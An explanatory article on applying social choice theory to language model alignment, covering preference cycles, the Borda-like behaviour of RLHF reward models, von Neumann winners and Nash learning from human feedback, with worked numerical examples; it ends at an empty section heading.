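# When aligned behavior should be random: lotteries over answers under cyclic preferences

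## How people's preferences over answers can form a cycle

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by showing people two answers to the same question, asking which is better, and training the model toward the answers people prefer. People often disagree, so a model that serves all of them needs a way to turn conflicting judgments into one pattern of behavior. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions based on their members' preferences, has dealt with the same problem for voters and committees since the eighteenth century. In the past few years, researchers have begun applying its results to AI.

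In 1785, Nicolas de Condorcet pointed out that majority preferences can form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the standard example: a third of a group ranks x above y above z, another third y above z above x, and the last third z above x above y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. Whichever option the group picks, most of its members would prefer one particular alternative.

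One response to such a cycle, which social choice theorists have studied since the 1960s, is to draw the outcome from a lottery whose probabilities follow from people's preferences. A chatbot that did this could properly give two different answers to the same question if asked twice.

### Policies, margins and winners

Most of the vocabulary comes from *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026). A prompt is the text a user sends, and a response is a complete answer to it. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to each prompt. A language model is a policy because it makes some responses to a prompt likely and others very unlikely. If one response gets probability 1, the policy is deterministic.

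For two responses y and y′, write P(y ≻ y′) for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The majority margin is the difference between the two camps:

M(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y)

If 70% of people prefer y and 30% prefer y′, the margin of y over y′ is 0.40. A Condorcet winner is a response with a positive margin against every other response. There can be at most one, since two Condorcet winners would each have to beat the other.

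These numbers measure what share of people prefer one answer to another, but not how strongly. Someone who slightly prefers y counts as much as someone who cannot stand y′. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey take only these pairwise shares as input, so this limitation applies to nearly everything that follows.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to lend money to a brother who has not repaid earlier loans. Response A recommends against the loan. Response B lays out considerations on both sides and recommends nothing. Response C asks the user some questions before going any further. The population ranks them as follows (the shares are invented):

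| Share of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Each of these rankings makes sense on its own. For instance, the 25% want the chatbot to understand the situation first, and if it doesn't, they prefer a plain recommendation to a list of pros and cons.

The 45% and 25% groups prefer A to B, so A beats B by 70 to 30. The 45% and 30% groups prefer B to C, so B beats C by 75 to 25. The 30% and 25% groups prefer C to A, so C beats A by 55 to 45. The margins are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no answer beats both of the others, which means there is no Condorcet winner.

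The majority preferences can form a cycle even though each person ranks the answers in a consistent order, because each majority is a different group of people. Anyone with a consistent ranking who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But only the 45% hold both of those preferences, and they are not a majority.

The cycle does not require these exact shares. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) worked out when three responses form a cycle. In a population with only the three rankings above, a cycle appears whenever each group is smaller than half the population. They also proved that, if there are no ties, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so considering only three responses is less limiting than it might seem.

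A Condorcet winner can still exist when some responses form a cycle. In another of their examples, three responses beat one another in a cycle, but a fourth beats all of them, by 53%, 52% and 51%. The fourth is the obvious choice, so the cycle among the other three doesn't matter. The hard case is the one in the table, where every response loses to at least one other.

### Why one score cannot represent a cycle

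The standard way to train a model on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It begins with annotators, who choose between pairs of responses. Developers then fit a reward model, usually another neural network, which gives each response to a prompt a single number r. The usual fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns a gap between two rewards into a probability:

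P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

The reward model predicts that an annotator will choose either of two responses with equal rewards 50% of the time, and will choose a response whose reward is higher by 1 about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most likely. In the last step, the language model generates responses, and training pushes it toward those with high reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

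A reward function that gives each response a single number cannot reproduce a cycle. To agree with the majorities in the example, it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which is impossible for any three numbers. Liu, Long and colleagues proved that, when there are no ties, some reward function agrees with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. Their result does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula, so replacing it with another formula would not help.

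Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a version of the argument that also measures how far the preferences are from fitting a reward function. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward gap between two responses must equal the log-odds of the preference, ln(p / (1 − p)). The gaps around a loop, from A to B to C and back to A, must sum to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. In the example, the log-odds are ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85, ln(75/25) ≈ 1.10 and ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20, which sum to about 2.15 instead of zero.

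More data will not close that gap. A more capable reward model may even have more such gaps. Dong and colleagues show that a richer internal representation lets the model distinguish more responses, which can expose cycles that a cruder representation had hidden. The same tradeoff holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

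### What reward learning does instead

When preferences form a cycle, training still produces the closest available fit. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley–Terry reward learning ranks responses as the Borda rule does. This voting rule scores each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Halpern and colleagues explain why with a short proof. At the best fit, slightly raising or lowering any one reward brings no improvement. This requires each response's average predicted win rate to equal its average win rate in the data. The predicted average rises with the reward, so a response with a higher reward must also have a higher average win rate in the data, which is its Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual averages to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo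 on tournament results.

The theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any score. Some developers replace the annotators' split with the majority's verdict before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the result then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many pairwise contests each response wins. A, B and C tie under this rule because each wins one contest.

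With the full shares, there is no tie. A wins 57.5% of the time against a random alternative (the average of 70% and 45%), B wins 52.5%, and C wins 40%. Idealized RLHF therefore ranks A first, although 55% of people prefer C to A.

Borda scoring can overrule a majority even when there is no cycle. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, imagine five people naming a favorite color. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the first choice of a majority and beats each other color by three votes to two. But Borda scoring gives a color one point each time a person ranks it above another color, so red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red scores highest because all five people rank it above green, while only three rank blue above green.

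The researchers then trained a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on 2,048 artificial comparisons that followed these preferences. After RLHF, the model answered "red" almost every time. When they removed green, which nobody ranks first, and trained again, the model's answer changed to "blue".

Red is a sensible compromise if the aim is an answer that few people strongly dislike. All five people rank it first or second, while two rank blue last, and Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favors this kind of broad acceptability. Green's effect on the result is harder to defend, since nobody's preference between red and blue changed when green was removed.

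The last step of RLHF tends to exaggerate the lead of whichever response is ahead. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the best policy for a choice between two responses. The policy's odds of giving the preferred response are the population's odds raised to the power 1/β, times the starting model's odds, where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the population splits 60 to 40, the starting model gives both responses equal probability, and β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The policy is then nearly deterministic, giving the majority's answer about 98% of the time even though the population is divided.

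### Three meanings of randomness

"Random" can describe the behavior a chatbot should aim for, the way it generates text, or chance differences between training runs. The case for a lottery over answers concerns only the first, so it is separate from the fact that chatbots already vary their replies.

Choosing a lottery as the target is a decision about what the model ought to do. In the 45/30/25 example, social choice theorists recommend a lottery called the von Neumann winner, which gives A, B and C each a positive probability. The next section calculates these probabilities from the margins. By that standard, a model that always gave response A would be making a mistake, even if many people liked each reply.

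A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature concentrates or spreads those probabilities. Sampling could carry out a lottery over answers, but it happens whether or not the target behavior is random. A model with a firm policy of giving response A will still word its recommendation differently from one day to the next.

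A model's answers may also vary in a way that nobody chose. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a language model before fine-tuning to a random dictatorship, a rule that picks one person at random and adopts that person's favorite option. The voters here are the people who wrote the training text, and those who wrote more are more likely to be picked. Such a model randomizes, but its probabilities depend on how much each person wrote online, and no one has argued that those are the right probabilities.

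When preferences do not determine which response wins, accidents of training do. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also ran their color experiment with a perfectly balanced cycle, in which a third of the population held each ranking and all three Borda scores were equal. A model trained with a method that aims at the lottery named each color about a third of the time, while one trained with RLHF answered "green" with probability 1. They attribute such outcomes to randomness in training, which can give one color a slightly higher reward for no good reason. The choice of green was therefore random from the developer's side, but every user would get green.

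The narrowing to one answer is probably systematic. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward causes it, even when several responses are valid. The answer that remains depends partly on chance.

Decisions about the training process can have a similar effect in larger models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey questions to which two demographic groups gave different majority answers, and varied each group's share of the training data from 0 to 100%. When the models answered directly, without reasoning first, they favored the larger group more strongly than the training data did, at least on questions that the training had covered. This effect was stronger when training ended with DPO than when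 it ended with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, though both sequences used the same two methods after the same first stage. In a follow-up with one of the models, a final round of DPO on evenly balanced data left most of an earlier lean in place. The experiments compared only two groups, so they contain no cycles, but they suggest that a model's apparent opinion can depend considerably on engineering decisions that developers may have made for other reasons.

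If developers adopt a lottery on purpose, its probabilities at least have a reason behind them. Suppose they have surveyed the population, found the 45/30/25 pattern, and trained the chatbot to follow the lottery exactly. Two people in the same situation ask about lending money to a brother. One gets a recommendation to refuse and the other gets a balanced list of considerations, and only the random draw explains the difference. If the chatbot's target is a lottery, is it behaving as it should when it follows that lottery?

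## The von Neumann winner and how to calculate it

Most lotteries over A, B and C would make poor targets. Suppose the chatbot gave each answer a third of the time. People comparing its answers with A would prefer A 55% of the time, counting it as an even split when the chatbot also gives A, so a chatbot that always gave A would do better. The von Neumann winner is a lottery that no single answer or other lottery beats more than half the time.

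### The definition

Take two policies, p and q, and one prompt. Write p(y) for the probability that p gives response y. The expected margin of p over q averages the majority margin over the draws of both policies:

M(p, q) = Σ p(y) · q(y′) · M(y, y′), summed over all pairs of responses

Researchers could measure the expected margin M(p, q) between policies p and q by drawing one response from each, asking a randomly chosen person which is better, and repeating this many times. The margin is the share of trials that p wins minus the share that q wins. Policy p is a von Neumann winner if M(p, q) ≥ 0 for every policy q.

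Although q can be a lottery, it is enough to check p against single responses. p's margin against a lottery is a weighted average of its margins against the responses in that lottery, so if no single response beats p, no lottery does. Social choice theorists call the von Neumann winner a maximal lottery, and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses both names for the same formula.

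### Why there is always one

The proof treats the comparison as a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Two players each pick a response without seeing the other's. If the first picks y and the second picks y′, the first gains M(y, y′) and the second loses the same amount. Rock-paper-scissors is also a zero-sum game, and it shows why randomizing helps. Any fixed choice loses to some other choice, but a player who picks each option with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent.

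John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this to every finite zero-sum game. The highest average payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest average payoff the second player can hold them to. This number is the value of the game.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, use the symmetry of the game to show that its value is zero. The second player can always copy the first player's lottery, and two identical lotteries have an expected margin of zero, so the value cannot be positive. The first player can copy too, so it cannot be negative. Some lottery therefore guarantees an expected margin of at least zero against every opponent. This lottery is, by definition, a von Neumann winner. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

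There is usually only one von Neumann winner. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), by Brandl and Brandt, describes the set of margins that allow more than one as negligible. In the simplest exception, two responses split the population 50 to 50, and every lottery over them is a von Neumann winner. With an odd number of voters who never rank two options equally, there is always exactly one.

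Exceptions may be more common with language models, which can word one answer in many ways. If people are indifferent between two wordings, and prefer each over any given alternative equally often, probability can move freely between them. That may be why Chen and colleagues remark that preference matrices typically have infinitely many equilibria. Having many equilibria of this kind is harmless, because each substantive answer keeps the same total probability.

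A computer can find the lottery by solving a linear program, an optimization problem in which the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums. It finds the probabilities that maximize a number v, where the lottery's expected margin against each response must be at least v. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), the time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of responses.

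### Solving the example

For three answers, pencil and paper will do. The margins are 0.40 for A over B, 0.50 for B over C and 0.10 for C over A. Suppose the winning lottery gives all three answers positive probability. Its expected margin against itself is zero, and that figure is a weighted average of its margins against A, B and C. None of these can be negative, so all of them must be zero:

- against A: −0.40 p(B) + 0.10 p(C) = 0
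- against B: 0.40 p(A) − 0.50 p(C) = 0
- against C: −0.10 p(A) + 0.50 p(B) = 0

The first equation gives p(C) = 4 p(B), and the third gives p(A) = 5 p(B). The probabilities must sum to 1, so p(B) = 0.10, and the von Neumann winner gives A 50%, B 10% and C 40%. This winner is unique because, by a lemma in Chen and colleagues' paper, if one von Neumann winner gives every response positive probability, then every von Neumann winner satisfies these equations.

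The next table checks the result. Each entry is the probability of a draw times its margin against the opponent.

| Opponent | Lottery draws A (50%) | Lottery draws B (10%) | Lottery draws C (40%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Always B | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Always C | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | 0 |

In any cycle of three responses, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins in this example happen to sum to 1, so each probability equals that margin.

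### Why the least popular favorite gets 40%

The lottery draws C 40% of the time, although only 25% of people rank C first and the Borda rule places it last. C gets that share because it is the only answer that beats A, and it does so narrowly. A's margin over B is four times C's margin over A, so the lottery must draw C four times as often as B to break even against A. B beats C by a wide margin, so drawing B 10% of the time is enough to keep C from beating the lottery.

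The probabilities can change in odd ways when people's preferences change. Suppose 5% of people switch from the ranking A, B, C to the ranking C, A, B. C has gained supporters at A's expense, but its probability stays at 40%, while A's falls from 50% to 40% and B's rises from 10% to 20%. A developer would find this hard to explain to someone who expects the probabilities to work like vote shares.

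Random dictatorship, which adopts the favorite of one randomly chosen person, does choose responses in proportion to their vote shares, giving A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%. The table below compares it with other policies by the largest margin that any single response has over each.

| Policy | A | B | C | Strongest opponent | Opponent's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | C | 0.10 |
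| Equal thirds | 33% | 33% | 33% | A | 0.10 |
| Random dictatorship | 45% | 30% | 25% | A | 0.095 |
| Von Neumann winner | 50% | 10% | 40% | none | 0 |

By this measure, random dictatorship is hardly better than always giving A. The losses are also small here, since a margin of 0.10 means losing 55 to 45.

The two rules also need different data. Random dictatorship depends on people's first choices, which can't be determined from pairwise shares. For example, one population might split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, and another between B, A, C and C, A, B. Every pairwise comparison is a tie in both populations, but people's favorites are A and C in the first and B and C in the second.

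Developers also cannot easily adjust the game to produce the proportions they want. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers games whose payoffs are a function of the pairwise preferences. It proves that no smooth function can guarantee a unique equilibrium matching a chosen target distribution, even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

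The lottery also depends on the size of each margin. Some authors keep only the margin's sign before solving the game, so a 51–49 win counts as much as a 99–1 win. The example then becomes ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and each answer gets a probability of one third. Developers who replace annotators' splits with the majority's verdict before training would be aiming at this equal lottery instead, perhaps without noticing.

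### When the lottery is not random

If there is a Condorcet winner, it receives probability 1. Every other response has a negative margin against it, so a lottery that sometimes drew another response would lose to it on average. Brandl and Brandt give an example with 900 voters in three equal groups, who rank three options 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-3-1. Option 1 wins both of its comparisons by 600 to 300. The von Neumann winner always selects it, although 300 voters rank it last. Random dictatorship would select option 2 a third of the time.

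If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the von Neumann winner gives that response probability 1. Apart from exact ties, the policy is random only when majority preferences form a cycle, so it is not a general method for giving minorities a share of the answers.

The change from one case to the other can be abrupt. If the three groups in the example made up 49%, 27% and 24% of the population, the lottery would give A 52%, B 2% and C 46%. With 51%, 26% and 23%, A would beat both other answers and get 100%. A two-point change in one group's share, which is within the error of many surveys, would take the chatbot from giving C almost half the time to never giving it.

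Shi and colleagues point out that when there is a Condorcet winner, errors in the estimated preferences don't change the result as long as every majority stays on the correct side of 50%. In a cycle, such errors do shift the probabilities. If the developers estimated A's win over B at 65 to 35 instead of 70 to 30, they would calculate a lottery of about 56%, 11% and 33%.

A similar rule covers cycles that involve only some of the responses. The Smith set is the smallest nonempty set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that response. In the 45/30/25 example, it contains all three responses.

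The support of a von Neumann winner always lies inside the Smith set. To see why, suppose a lottery sometimes drew a response from outside. Compare it with a second lottery, which keeps the same relative probabilities inside the set and drops everything else. Draws from inside tie with the second lottery on average, and draws from outside lose to it. The first lottery therefore loses overall, so it cannot be a von Neumann winner. (If it drew only from outside, any member of the set would beat it.)

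A response can belong to the Smith set and still get probability 0 in the von Neumann winner. Suppose a response D tells the user to see a financial counselor. The 30% group ranks D third, just above A. Most of the 25% group (21% of the population) ranks it second, also just above A. Everyone else ranks D last. D then beats A by 51 to 49, which puts it in the Smith set. But B and C beat D by wide margins, and the 50/10/40 lottery over A, B and C has an expected margin of about 0.45 over D, so that lottery remains the von Neumann winner when D is added.

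### From voting theory to language models

Germain Kreweras first considered maximal lotteries in 1965. Peter Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984 and studied them in more detail, according to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig. Fishburn's version allowed the margins to be transformed in various ways, including by keeping only their signs. Economists later rediscovered the idea.

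The name "von Neumann winner" comes from *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), by Dudík and colleagues. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) credits them with introducing the concept to overcome limitations of the Borda and Copeland winners. In a dueling bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses two options and learns only which one won. The context is information the program sees before choosing, such as a description of a web user. For a chatbot, the context would be the prompt. In this setting, Dudík and colleagues define the winner as a lottery over policies, each of which specifies a choice for every context.

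In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) took the von Neumann winner as the goal of learning from human feedback when no reward function fits the preferences. They proved that existing algorithms for games between reinforcement learners can find it.

### Training a model toward the lottery

A developer cannot run the linear program on every possible response, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 sequences of 100 tokens, though almost all are nonsense. But a good lottery needs only a few of them. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) proves that, no matter how many options exist, some lottery over a number of them proportional to 1/ε² has an expected margin of at least −ε against every option. That result does not give the developer a language model that draws from the lottery.

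Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the model itself. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a random annotator prefers the first. Because its input is a pair, a preference model can represent a cycle. Training then looks for the policy π with the best worst-case win rate:

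maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Each policy responds without seeing the other's response, except in a variant called Stackelberg learning, where one policy responds second and sees the first one's response. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the solution is the maximal lottery if annotators who are indifferent between two responses choose each with equal probability.

Because the game is symmetric, one model can play both sides, an arrangement called self-play. The model generates several responses to a prompt, and the preference model estimates how often each would beat the model's other responses. Training then raises the probability of responses with high win rates. In Direct Nash Optimization, which Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, describe and test, the ideal update is

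new probability of y ∝ current probability of y × exp(win rate of y / η)

where a larger η means a smaller step.

Suppose a model starts by giving A, B and C a third of the time each. Their win rates against the model's own responses are 55%, 52% and 43%, so the first step favors A, as it would in RLHF. RLHF then keeps the rewards fixed and continues to move toward A, but in self-play the opponent changes along with the model. Once the model mostly gives A, C has the highest win rate, at nearly 55%, and its probability begins to rise. When C becomes common enough, B starts to gain, and then A again.

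### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Practical versions of NLHF keep RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model, which is called the reference policy. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, write the first player's objective as

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ reference) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ reference)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy's probabilities are from the reference's, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium, even if the original game had many (*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, 2026).

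However, that equilibrium is a different lottery, in which each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(win rate / τ). If the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability and τ = 0.01, the probabilities are about 52%, 11% and 37%, which is close to the von Neumann winner. With τ = 0.1, they are about 51%, 24% and 25%, and always giving A beats this lottery by a margin of 0.07. A reference model that rarely asks the user questions would lower C's probability further. The final lottery then partly reflects the reference model instead of people's preferences.

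### Why the last checkpoint matters

For many NLHF methods, the mathematical guarantee covers only the average of the policies over the whole run, not any single checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at one point in training). Wu and colleagues, for example, prove that the average approaches equilibrium with an error that shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

The average of a training run's checkpoints can be close to the target even if no single checkpoint is. In the example, a run might circle the target, giving mostly A for a while, then mostly C, then mostly B. Its average over time could be close to 50/10/40 even if each checkpoint nearly always gave the same answer. To deploy the average, the developer would have to keep all the checkpoints and pick one at random for each request, which Chen and colleagues consider to require enormous storage and computation. If the developer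 releases only the last checkpoint, a guarantee about the average doesn't apply to it.

The reference penalty is one remedy, since methods exist whose last checkpoint converges in the penalized game, but the penalty shifts the equilibrium they converge to. Chen and colleagues studied optimistic multiplicative weights update, which uses no penalty. At each round the model takes a trial step based on the previous feedback, collects new feedback at the trial point, and then takes the real step from where it started. This damps the circling. They proved that, after an initial phase, the last policy's distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence.

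The experiments used artificial preference matrices with 10 responses, and then with 100 responses and a small neural network as the policy. The penalized methods stalled at a distance from the equilibrium that depended on the size of the penalty. Three competing methods failed to converge, even after an extensive search for good settings. With 10 responses, the optimistic method kept approaching the equilibrium on every matrix, and it also did best with the neural network.

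The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. This holds in the 45/30/25 example, but not for a real language model, which can produce gibberish that should get probability 0. Chen and colleagues also lacked the computing resources to try the method on a large language model.

### Do trained models actually mix?

The three-color experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues is the most direct evidence, and its results match the theory's predictions. Under a balanced cycle, the model trained with a self-play method called SPO gave each color about a third of the time. When blue was the Condorcet winner, the same method led to the answer "blue" almost every time, whether or not green was an option.

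A balanced cycle is a weak test of the exact probabilities, though, because random dictatorship and the version of the lottery that ignores the size of the margins would also give equal thirds. The three methods would give different probabilities on an uneven cycle such as 45/30/25. The experiment also used one-word answers to one question, so it does not show that self-play can balance three kinds of advice that a model might word in thousands of ways.

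The 2026 results involve realistic prompts but measure win rates against GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues ran three rounds of Direct Nash Optimization on two open models. The length-corrected win rate rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. But the models answered at a temperature of 0.001, which makes a model give almost the same reply every time, so the evaluation could not have detected a lottery. Tsai and colleagues note that they did not test intransitive preferences or evaluate the mixture of checkpoints to which the guarantee applies.

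Their training data was very unlikely to contain cycles anyway. An AI annotator scored all the candidate responses to a prompt side by side on a scale from 0 to 6, and the training pairs came from those scores. Like rewards, such scores rank the responses, so preferences based on them cannot form a cycle.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and calculates a lottery for each prompt. The method samples up to 64 responses, has a preference model compare every pair, and solves the linear program for those responses. With 64 responses, that takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt. On three datasets, the win rate against reference answers rose from 62.9% to 73.5%, from 44.1% to 68.8% and from 23.9% to 48.8%. If one response beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. The win rates don't show how often the lottery is instead spread over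 several responses, but this would be easy to check because the method calculates the probabilities explicitly.

Win rates are a poor way to test for mixing. Suppose the reference answer in the lending example is always B. A model that always gives A wins 70% of the time, while a perfect von Neumann winner wins 50%. Against any fixed opponent, some single response does at least as well as the lottery. The lottery's advantage is that no opponent can beat it more than half the time. A proper test would ask a model the same question many times after training on a known, uneven cycle, and compare how often it gives each answer with the calculated probabilities. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests mixing directly, but in a matching-pennies game rather than after training on preferences.

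## In what sense the lottery is optimal

The definition picks out the 50/10/40 lottery, but a developer still needs a reason to use it. Theorists have offered three kinds of reasons: no other policy beats the lottery on average, no other rule satisfies certain consistency conditions, and the lottery limits the harm of not knowing how strongly people feel. Each argument has premises that a developer could reject.

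### No policy beats it on average

The worst-case argument has two premises. The first is that one policy is better than another if a randomly chosen person would more often prefer its answer. The second is that a developer should judge a policy by the alternative that does best against it. If there is only one von Neumann winner, it is therefore the right policy, because every other policy loses to some alternative.

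The premise about alternatives looks odd because users don't face an opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, randomizing stops an opponent from exploiting a predictable player. But someone who asks a chatbot about lending money to a brother gets one answer and never sees what another policy would have produced, and nobody gains by predicting that the answer will be A.

One reply is to treat the opponent as a critic. If the chatbot always gives A, a critic can point out that 55% of people prefer C to A, but if it follows the lottery, no critic can name a policy that people would prefer on average. The advantage is modest because the lottery only ties with A, so no majority favors switching from A to the lottery.

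The reply also works only against critics who speak before the draw. Once the chatbot has given an answer, most people prefer a different one: 55% prefer C to A, 70% prefer A to B, and 75% prefer B to C. Weighted by the lottery's probabilities, these figures average 64.5%, compared with 55% if the chatbot always gives A. A critic who waits for the draw therefore has, on average, a stronger complaint against the lottery than against always giving A.

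Some opponents are real, such as the competing models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A company that wants to avoid losing to any competitor there has a reason to randomize, but that reason is to protect its ranking, not to help its users.

A better defense is that if no policy beats the lottery, then the policy that would serve users best doesn't beat it either, even though the developer doesn't know which policy that is. This limits how much worse the lottery can be than that policy.

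### Consistency across populations and wordings

Another approach starts from axioms, conditions that a good rule should satisfy whatever the preferences are. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* uses two main axioms.

Population-consistency requires that if a rule recommends the same lottery for two populations, it also recommends that lottery for the two combined. If a developer surveys two countries and gets the lottery 50/10/40 in both, it would be strange for the pooled surveys to give a different one. The von Neumann winner satisfies this condition because each pooled margin is a weighted average of the two countries' margins, so if no response beats the lottery in either country, none beats it in the pool.

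Rules that pick a single answer have more trouble staying consistent when populations are combined. Suppose the first country has the 45/30/25 pattern, and the rule picks A because A's only defeat is narrow. In a second country of the same size, 51% rank the answers A, C, B and 49% rank them C, A, B, so A is the Condorcet winner. In the combined population, C beats A by 52 to 48 and B by 62.5 to 37.5. A rule that always picks a Condorcet winner must then pick C, although it picked A in both countries. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites a 1978 proof by Young and Levenglick that every nonrandom rule that always picks a Condorcet winner produces such a conflict for some populations.

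The von Neumann winner doesn't violate population-consistency here, because its lotteries for the two countries differ and so the condition doesn't apply. The example also shows how little the condition requires, since it allows A to get 50% in one country, 100% in the other and 0% in the combined population.

Composition-consistency concerns variants of the same option. Suppose the developers add C′, which asks the same questions as C in a different order, and everyone ranks C and C′ next to each other. A and B must then keep their probabilities, and C and C′ must split C's old 40% in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only two options. If 60% of people prefer C to C′, the von Neumann winner gives C the full 40%.

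The Borda rule fails this test. Suppose we add a second version of C that differs only in the order of its questions, and all the answers appear equally often in comparisons. Because B does well against C, B's average win rate rises from 52.5% to 60%, while A's falls from 57.5% to 53.3%. Idealized RLHF would then switch its top answer from A to B.

Random dictatorship keeps the probabilities of A and B the same but can divide C's probability between C and C′ in a way that violates composition-consistency. Suppose 60% of the whole population prefers C to C′, but the 25% who rank C or C′ first all prefer C′. Random dictatorship gives C′ the whole 25%. Composition-consistency would require 15% for C and 10% for C′, because random dictatorship would split the probability 60 to 40 if they were the only options.

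Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved that no nonrandom rule satisfies both axioms, and that the only lottery rule that does is the one that selects von Neumann winners. The theorem also assumes that the rule treats all people alike and responds continuously to their preferences, in a sense that allows jumps at ties. If the rule accepts two lotteries, it must accept any mixture of them. With one person and two options, it must pick the option that person prefers. Finally, it must be decisive, recommending more than one lottery only in exceptional cases. Without decisiveness, a rule could also pass by excluding only the responses that everyone ranks below the same alternative and accepting every lottery over the rest.

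Together, the two axioms imply majority rule between two options, although neither refers to majorities. A developer who thinks that a 60–40 split should produce a 60–40 mixture must therefore reject one of the axioms, and composition-consistency is the natural choice. Its weaker version requires only that adding variants of one answer not change the probabilities of the others, and random dictatorship satisfies it. With this weaker version, the theorem singles out the von Neumann winner only if we also require that a Condorcet winner always win. The axiomatic case against random dictatorship thus depends either on the full axiom's rule for how variants of an answer divide its probability or on assuming majority rule directly.

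### Arrow's conditions

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Arrow required the group to prefer x to y whenever everyone does. He also required the group's preference between x and y to depend only on how individuals rank those two. He proved that only dictatorships, in which one fixed person's preferences always prevail, satisfy both conditions.

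In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2020), Brandl and Brandt showed that the conditions become compatible when the options include lotteries, and that they then lead to the von Neumann winner. The theorem requires equal treatment of people and continuous, convex preferences over lotteries, but it drops Arrow's requirement that the group's preferences be transitive. It holds only if each person prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the better response.

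That last assumption is strong. Someone who ranks answer A above B and B above C would have to be indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin flip between A and C, because the flip is as likely to give a better answer than B as a worse one. But someone who thought B was almost as good as A, and C was useless, would prefer B.

A related property needs no assumption about how people compare lotteries. If a lottery is the choice from a set of responses, it remains the choice after the developer removes responses that it never draws. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* includes this in a condition called agenda-consistency. RLHF violated this property in the earlier three-color experiment. The model almost never answered green, but removing green changed its answer from red to blue.

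### Average utility when developers see only comparisons

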